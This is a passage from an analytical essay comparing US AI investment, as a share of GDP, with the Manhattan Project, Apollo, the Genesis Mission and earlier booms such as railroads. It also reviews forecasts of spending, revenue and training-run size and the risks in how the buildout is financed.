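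American AI chips belong to several competing developers and cloud companies, so no single training run can use them all. A national project could pool them. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, even if it used no larger a share of its chips for its biggest run. The largest runs were growing by about that factor each year, so pooling would move progress forward by roughly a year. The two-year acceleration in their headline presumably also requires putting a larger share of the chips into one run.

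New money would achieve less. If the government spent $244 billion a year on top of private purchases, and chipmakers could somehow fill all the orders, the country would have about twice as many new chips. At a growth rate of fourfold a year, that doubling equals six months of growth.

However, the calculation leaves out the revenue lost by pooling the chips. They also serve paying customers, and a run that occupied nearly all of them for 100 days would interrupt the revenue that supports the private trend. A government might accept that in an emergency, but it would be a much bigger step than appropriating 0.4% of GDP. Neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo is a precedent for it, because neither began by taking over a large commercial industry.

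### Calls for a project

Berg and Ho were responding to a proposal in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024). The first of the report's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 members of the commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, voted to approve the report. The commission asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that determines which orders suppliers must fill first. The Manhattan Project had used a similar rating, AAA.

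The recommendation does not specify a budget, and the commission more or less left the details to the executive branch. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would entail, commissioner Michael Kuiken mentioned the space race and Apollo, and said the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies. Such a program could leave the companies competing with one another, and would then miss most of the gain from pooling.

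Aschenbrenner went further and predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. One objection is that the same reasoning would have led people to expect Manhattan Projects for electricity, steel, computing and the internet. All four grew quickly and became essential to armies, but the government mostly remained a customer. It kept the designs of particular weapons secret and left the industries behind them open. If AI is an input to thousands of products, as electricity is, the government can buy it and protect only the military applications.

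The counterargument is that advanced AI has a bottleneck that electricity lacked. Only a few organizations can afford the largest clusters, and a rival who stole a finished model would get much of the benefit without paying for a cluster. This is a strong reason for the government to impose security rules and control chip exports, but a weaker reason for it to own the clusters, let alone pay for them, when private investors are willing to.

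### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a national project so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its aim is different. The Energy Department is to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. IFP, a think tank, objected that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis had 26, from fusion energy to predicting water supplies.

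Its early funding was small. By IFP's count, the department awarded $320 million to build a shared computing and data platform and offered another $294 million for work on the 26 challenges, mostly out of existing budgets. The president's fiscal 2027 budget requested $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing that would support the mission, but the House signaled that it would not provide the money. The budget would also cut the department's Office of Science by 13%, to $7.1 billion, according to FedScoop.

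The largest figure is from July 2026, when Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reported that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects. Even if they spent $5 billion in a single year, it would be about 0.016% of GDP, one twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak-year share. Some of the money may not be new science funding. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes reports that the department was diverting research funds to Genesis, but Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, disputed them.

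Later awards did not change the scale. In October the department announced another $159 million for Genesis projects (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's total at 297 projects. The wording of that title follows an executive order that Trump had signed nine days earlier, so it does not by itself indicate a race to build superhuman AI. The order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*).

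On the day he signed it, Trump also reached an accord with the heads of the leading AI companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". This is nearly the opposite of bringing the companies' chips under one government project.

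## 2025 to 2026: AI spending reaches and passes both shares

While federal agencies were committing about $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, private companies were investing more than a hundred times as much in AI in the United States. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that data-center investment had reached about 1% of US GDP. That is well above the 0.4% that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each reached in their peak years, and above the 0.8% that Berg and Ho give for all of NASA.

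Seven months later, Epoch's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gave a lower figure, putting AI infrastructure at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The figure is lower because Juniewicz's method leaves out a lot that other estimates include, not because spending fell.

### What the estimates count

The national accounts have no separate line for AI, three Federal Reserve economists note in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Analysts therefore have to estimate AI investment from official statistics on computers and construction or from companies' financial reports.

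Juniewicz mostly used official statistics. Businesses were buying computers long before the AI boom, so Juniewicz extended the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases to the present and attributed only the spending above it to AI. The total also includes data-center construction and an estimate for networking equipment. It excludes data centers abroad, even those built by American companies. With ordinary computer purchases included, spending on computing infrastructure is about 1.5% of GDP, up from an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022.

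In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman uses a similar method to estimate that above-trend spending was 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. He puts all spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Two more quarters of growth probably explain much of the difference between his 1.3% and Juniewicz's 0.8%. He also uses the official category for communications equipment, which Juniewicz avoided because it includes ordinary telecom and office networks.

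Figures based on company reports are higher. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at a forecast $755 billion for 2026, or 2.4% of US GDP. But this compares worldwide spending with one country's GDP, and it includes assets such as Amazon's warehouses. The same five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, or 0.6% of GDP, so by this measure they had passed the Manhattan Project's share before the AI boom began.

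Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) corrects for both problems. The dollar amounts in steps 2 and 3 are approximate, because they use Wachter and Wachter's 2022 total:

1. Analysts expect the big US cloud and data-center companies, known as hyperscalers, to spend $794 billion in 2026.
2. Goldman subtracts what they spent in 2022, on the view that nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. This leaves about $640 billion.
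3. It adds AI spending by other companies, including private and foreign ones. The worldwide total is about $1 trillion, so these companies account for roughly $360 billion.
4. It uses the locations of announced projects to estimate how much of the investment is in the United States. The answer is $581 billion, or 1.8% of US GDP.

Goldman's US figure is still higher than Furman's, likely in part because Goldman subtracts a fixed 2022 amount, while Furman subtracts a trend that would normally rise as the economy grows. The highest figure, 3.5%, comes from the economics newsletter Apricitas, which counts all software development along with computers and data centers. Much of that software has little to do with AI.

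| Estimate | What it counts | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz, first quarter of 2026 | AI infrastructure in the US, with computers above trend | 0.8% |
| Furman, third quarter of 2026 | US data centers and equipment above trend | 1.3% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | AI investment in the US | 1.8% |
| Wachter and Wachter, 2026 | All capital expenditure of five companies, worldwide | 2.4% |
| Furman, third quarter of 2026 | All US data centers, computers and communications equipment | 2.5% |
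| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | AI investment worldwide | about 3.1% (0.9% of world GDP) |
| Apricitas, early 2026 | All US software, computers and data centers | 3.5% |

Furman assumes that 75% of the above-trend spending goes to imported equipment, so only about 0.3% of GDP pays for things made or built in the United States. That is less than the Manhattan Project's 0.4%, most of which went into plants on American soil. The 0.3% figure is the better measure of how much American labor and material AI is using up. But forecasters have mostly wanted to know how much someone would be willing to pay, and that total should include imports because a company pays the full price of a chip wherever it was made.

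### When spending passed each share

The earliest date comes from an estimate by Jens Nordvig of Exante Data, based on Nvidia's revenue. A Bloomberg column by Justin Fox, republished by Advisor Perspectives, reports Nordvig's estimates of AI data center spending as 0.3% of GDP in 2023, 0.8% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. On those figures, AI spending in 2024 passed the Manhattan Project's and Apollo's shares of GDP and matched that of NASA as a whole.

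Company accounts suggest a slightly later date. The largest data-center companies spent $79 billion in the first quarter of 2025, $100 billion in the second and $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). Subtracting average quarterly spending in 2022 leaves an annual rate of about 0.5% of US GDP in early 2025 and 0.8% by the middle of that year.

Both of these measures probably include data centers outside the United States. The US-only measure is closest to how Stine and others calculated the shares for the two programs, and it gives the latest dates. Furman finds that spending started to rise above trend in mid-2024, and Juniewicz estimates it at 0.8% in early 2026. It therefore probably passed 0.4% during 2025 and reached NASA's 0.8% around the start of 2026.

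### Aschenbrenner's forecasts so far

Aschenbrenner guessed in June 2024 that the world would invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Goldman's estimate of $1 trillion for 2026 is twice his figure for that year and equal to his figure for 2027.

His later figures, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030, look harder to reach. Goldman projects AI investment of 1.3% of world GDP in 2027 (roughly $1.5 trillion) and 1.4% in 2028 (roughly $1.7 trillion). That would put investment below his 2028 figure, though it was ahead of his earlier ones. Goldman also says that analysts' forecasts for 2027 are probably too low, and analysts have kept raising such forecasts, so it is too early to tell whether investment will reach his later figures.

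He was somewhat too optimistic about revenue, expecting a big technology company to be earning $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November report on its securities filing, a rate of $68 billion a year. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. The two figures are not quite comparable, since Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. Neither company had reached $100 billion, but Anthropic's revenue had grown 47% from the previous quarter, and another quarter of growth at that pace would bring its annual rate to about $100 billion.

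Part of the forecast's error comes from his arithmetic. If OpenAI's $2 billion of February 2024 had kept doubling every six months, it would have reached $100 billion around December 2026, half a year later than he said. OpenAI is one doubling short of that trend, which is close for such a simple extrapolation.

So investment has exceeded his forecast while revenue has fallen short of it, which leaves investors covering a wider gap than the essay implied.

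### Earlier investment booms

Companies are paying for the AI buildout, so earlier private investment booms are an obvious alternative reference class. American railroads were the largest of the infrastructure booms. Fox combines a 1960 history of railroad investment with modern GDP estimates and finds that this investment averaged 2.4% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s and came close to 6% in its peak year. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok 2026) puts the telecom boom's peak at 1.2% of GDP in 2000 and the housing boom's at 6.6% in 2005.

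By these standards, AI investment in 2026 is large but within the range of past booms. The housing figure includes ordinary homebuilding, which was already a big part of the economy before the boom. Slok finds that housing's share of GDP rose by 2.2 percentage points from the mid-1990s to 2005. Analysts' forecasts imply that data-center spending will rise by 2.5 points between 2023 and 2027, in less than half the time.

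*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, makes the most ambitious projection. It estimates that the United States will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. The estimate starts from the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus, about $41 billion, two-thirds of which goes to computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later, some of which they will pay for before 2033. He also assumes that developers will never finish another 227 gigawatts of planned capacity, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

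Van Nieuwerburgh's draft from March had a lower projection, and its averages for the earlier booms were different too:

| Boom | Average, September version | Average, March draft | Peak year, from other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.24% | 2.4% | over 4% to nearly 6% |
| Interstate highways | 1.1% | 1.6% | — |
| Telecom and fiber | 1.10% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Electrification | 0.5% | 1.1% | — |
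| Housing | — | — | 6.6% |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.63% | 2.8% | — |

The average for electrification fell by more than half between drafts, while the one for telecom rose by more than a third. Some of the periods changed, but revisions this large show how rough the historical figures are. Official US GDP data begin in 1929, so economists have had to reconstruct GDP for the railroad era. In Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), a podcast that Xu Chao of Wallstreetcn covered in Chinese, Van Nieuwerburgh says that the historical estimates do not all use the same basis, that railroad investment passed 4% of GDP in some years, and that the railroad figures leave out locomotives and cars. (The highways don't belong among private booms at all, because governments paid for them.)

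The claim that AI will be bigger than the railroads compares average annual spending as a share of GDP. AI's projected average of 3.63% is still below the railroads' best years. The railroad boom also lasted longer. Its twenty years at 2.24% add up to about 45% of one year's GDP, compared with 29% for AI's eight years at 3.63%.

Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion total also depends on a steep rise that has not happened yet. If the United States invests 1.3% of GDP in 2025, as Nordvig estimated, and then follows Goldman's figures of 1.8%, 2.5% and 2.8% through 2028, it would have to average about 5% from 2029 to 2032, near the railroads' peak, to reach that total. *‘Bigger than a Breadbox’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal also cautioned that the total could be substantially lower.

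Even at an equal share of GDP, AI spending would buy less durable assets than railroad spending did. Fox notes that Americans still rely on some railroad infrastructure from 1873 and doubts that Nvidia's 2025 chips will be much use even ten years later. Companies will have to spend a growing part of their budgets replacing old chips, and each generation has only a few years to pay for itself.

### What limits investors

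One objection to Carey's and Cotra's ceilings is that the Manhattan Project and Apollo did not have to earn back their cost. A company that expects to get back more than it invests has reason to keep investing, even past the spending levels those programs reached.

The objection is right, and 2026 is good evidence for it, because companies passed 0.4% of GDP without slowing down. Their spending is limited instead by the profit it can earn. If they keep investing $1 trillion a year, they will eventually need profits before depreciation of more than $1 trillion a year to make it worthwhile. The size of the economy therefore still matters, because it affects how much customers will pay for AI.

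Wachter and Wachter use this reasoning in reverse, inferring from companies' spending what those companies must expect. In their model, a company buys equipment until the expected return on the last dollar just covers depreciation and the return that investors require. If AI becomes twice as productive, it is profitable to own twice as much equipment, and investment surges until companies have it. AI has to become about 2.7 times as productive to justify the investment that Wachter and Wachter project through 2027. That alone would add 5 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030. They then allow a 50% chance a year, for two years, of another jump of the same size. The added growth then ranges from 5 to 58 points, and AI's share of the economy from 8% to 39%.

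These figures describe what would make the spending rational, not what will happen. Telecom companies in the 1990s also expected enough revenue to justify what they built. The estimate relies on $1.09 trillion of capital expenditure in 2027, although no company had issued formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter also assume that financing adjusts without friction, which is the most doubtful assumption.

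Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026, for the first time. They increasingly raise the rest through leases, joint ventures and private lenders. At Hyperion, Meta's data-center project in Louisiana, a separate company issued $27 billion of debt against about $30 billion of assets, so a 10% fall in the project's value would wipe out its owners' stake. The debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. On the podcast, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the debt in structures of this kind at about $1.4 trillion, roughly half of it held by banks, but says it is too early to conclude that they threaten the financial system.

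*Financing the AI boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, likewise concludes that the risks to financial stability are moderate, but that the boom depends on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. If lenders lose confidence, spending could drop quickly. Slok points out that investment growing by 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year can shrink about as fast. Cash flow, borrowing costs and AI revenue are therefore better warning signs for forecasters than how close spending is to any historical share of GDP.

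Government budgets would matter again if private finance failed or a government took over the industry. The Manhattan Project's share of GDP, 0.4%, would be about $130 billion in 2026, less than a quarter of Goldman's estimate for US AI investment that year. If the government replaced private investors and spent only that share, AI investment would collapse unless it also took over the chips that companies already owned. It might be able to buy them cheaply. Henderson (2026), in *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history*, quotes the financial historian Mark Higgins on Americans who profited from buying distressed railroads after crashes, but chips would lose their value much sooner than railroad track.

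### From spending to training runs

Only a small part of this spending goes into any single training run, whereas Carey and Cotra were trying to estimate the cost of a single run. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Each of those models used less than five times GPT-4's training compute, and less than a two-thousandth of the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Berg and Ho thought a national project could reach by the end of 2027.

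At the hardware prices Berg and Ho used, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about $90 million of chip time, assuming chips last four years. Some runs have been larger, and Berg and Ho's figures imply that one had already used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2025. Five companies' capital expenditure more than tripled between 2024 and 2026, yet a leading developer could still train most of its new models for a tiny fraction of the total. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

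Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A forecaster converting a share of GDP into the size of a training run therefore has to estimate what fraction of the computing power goes into that run, which developers rarely disclose. The price of computing power is uncertain too. Berg and Ho assumed that a dollar would buy 30% more of it every year, but import prices for computers, peripherals and chips rose 20% in the year to August 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Parekh summarizes.
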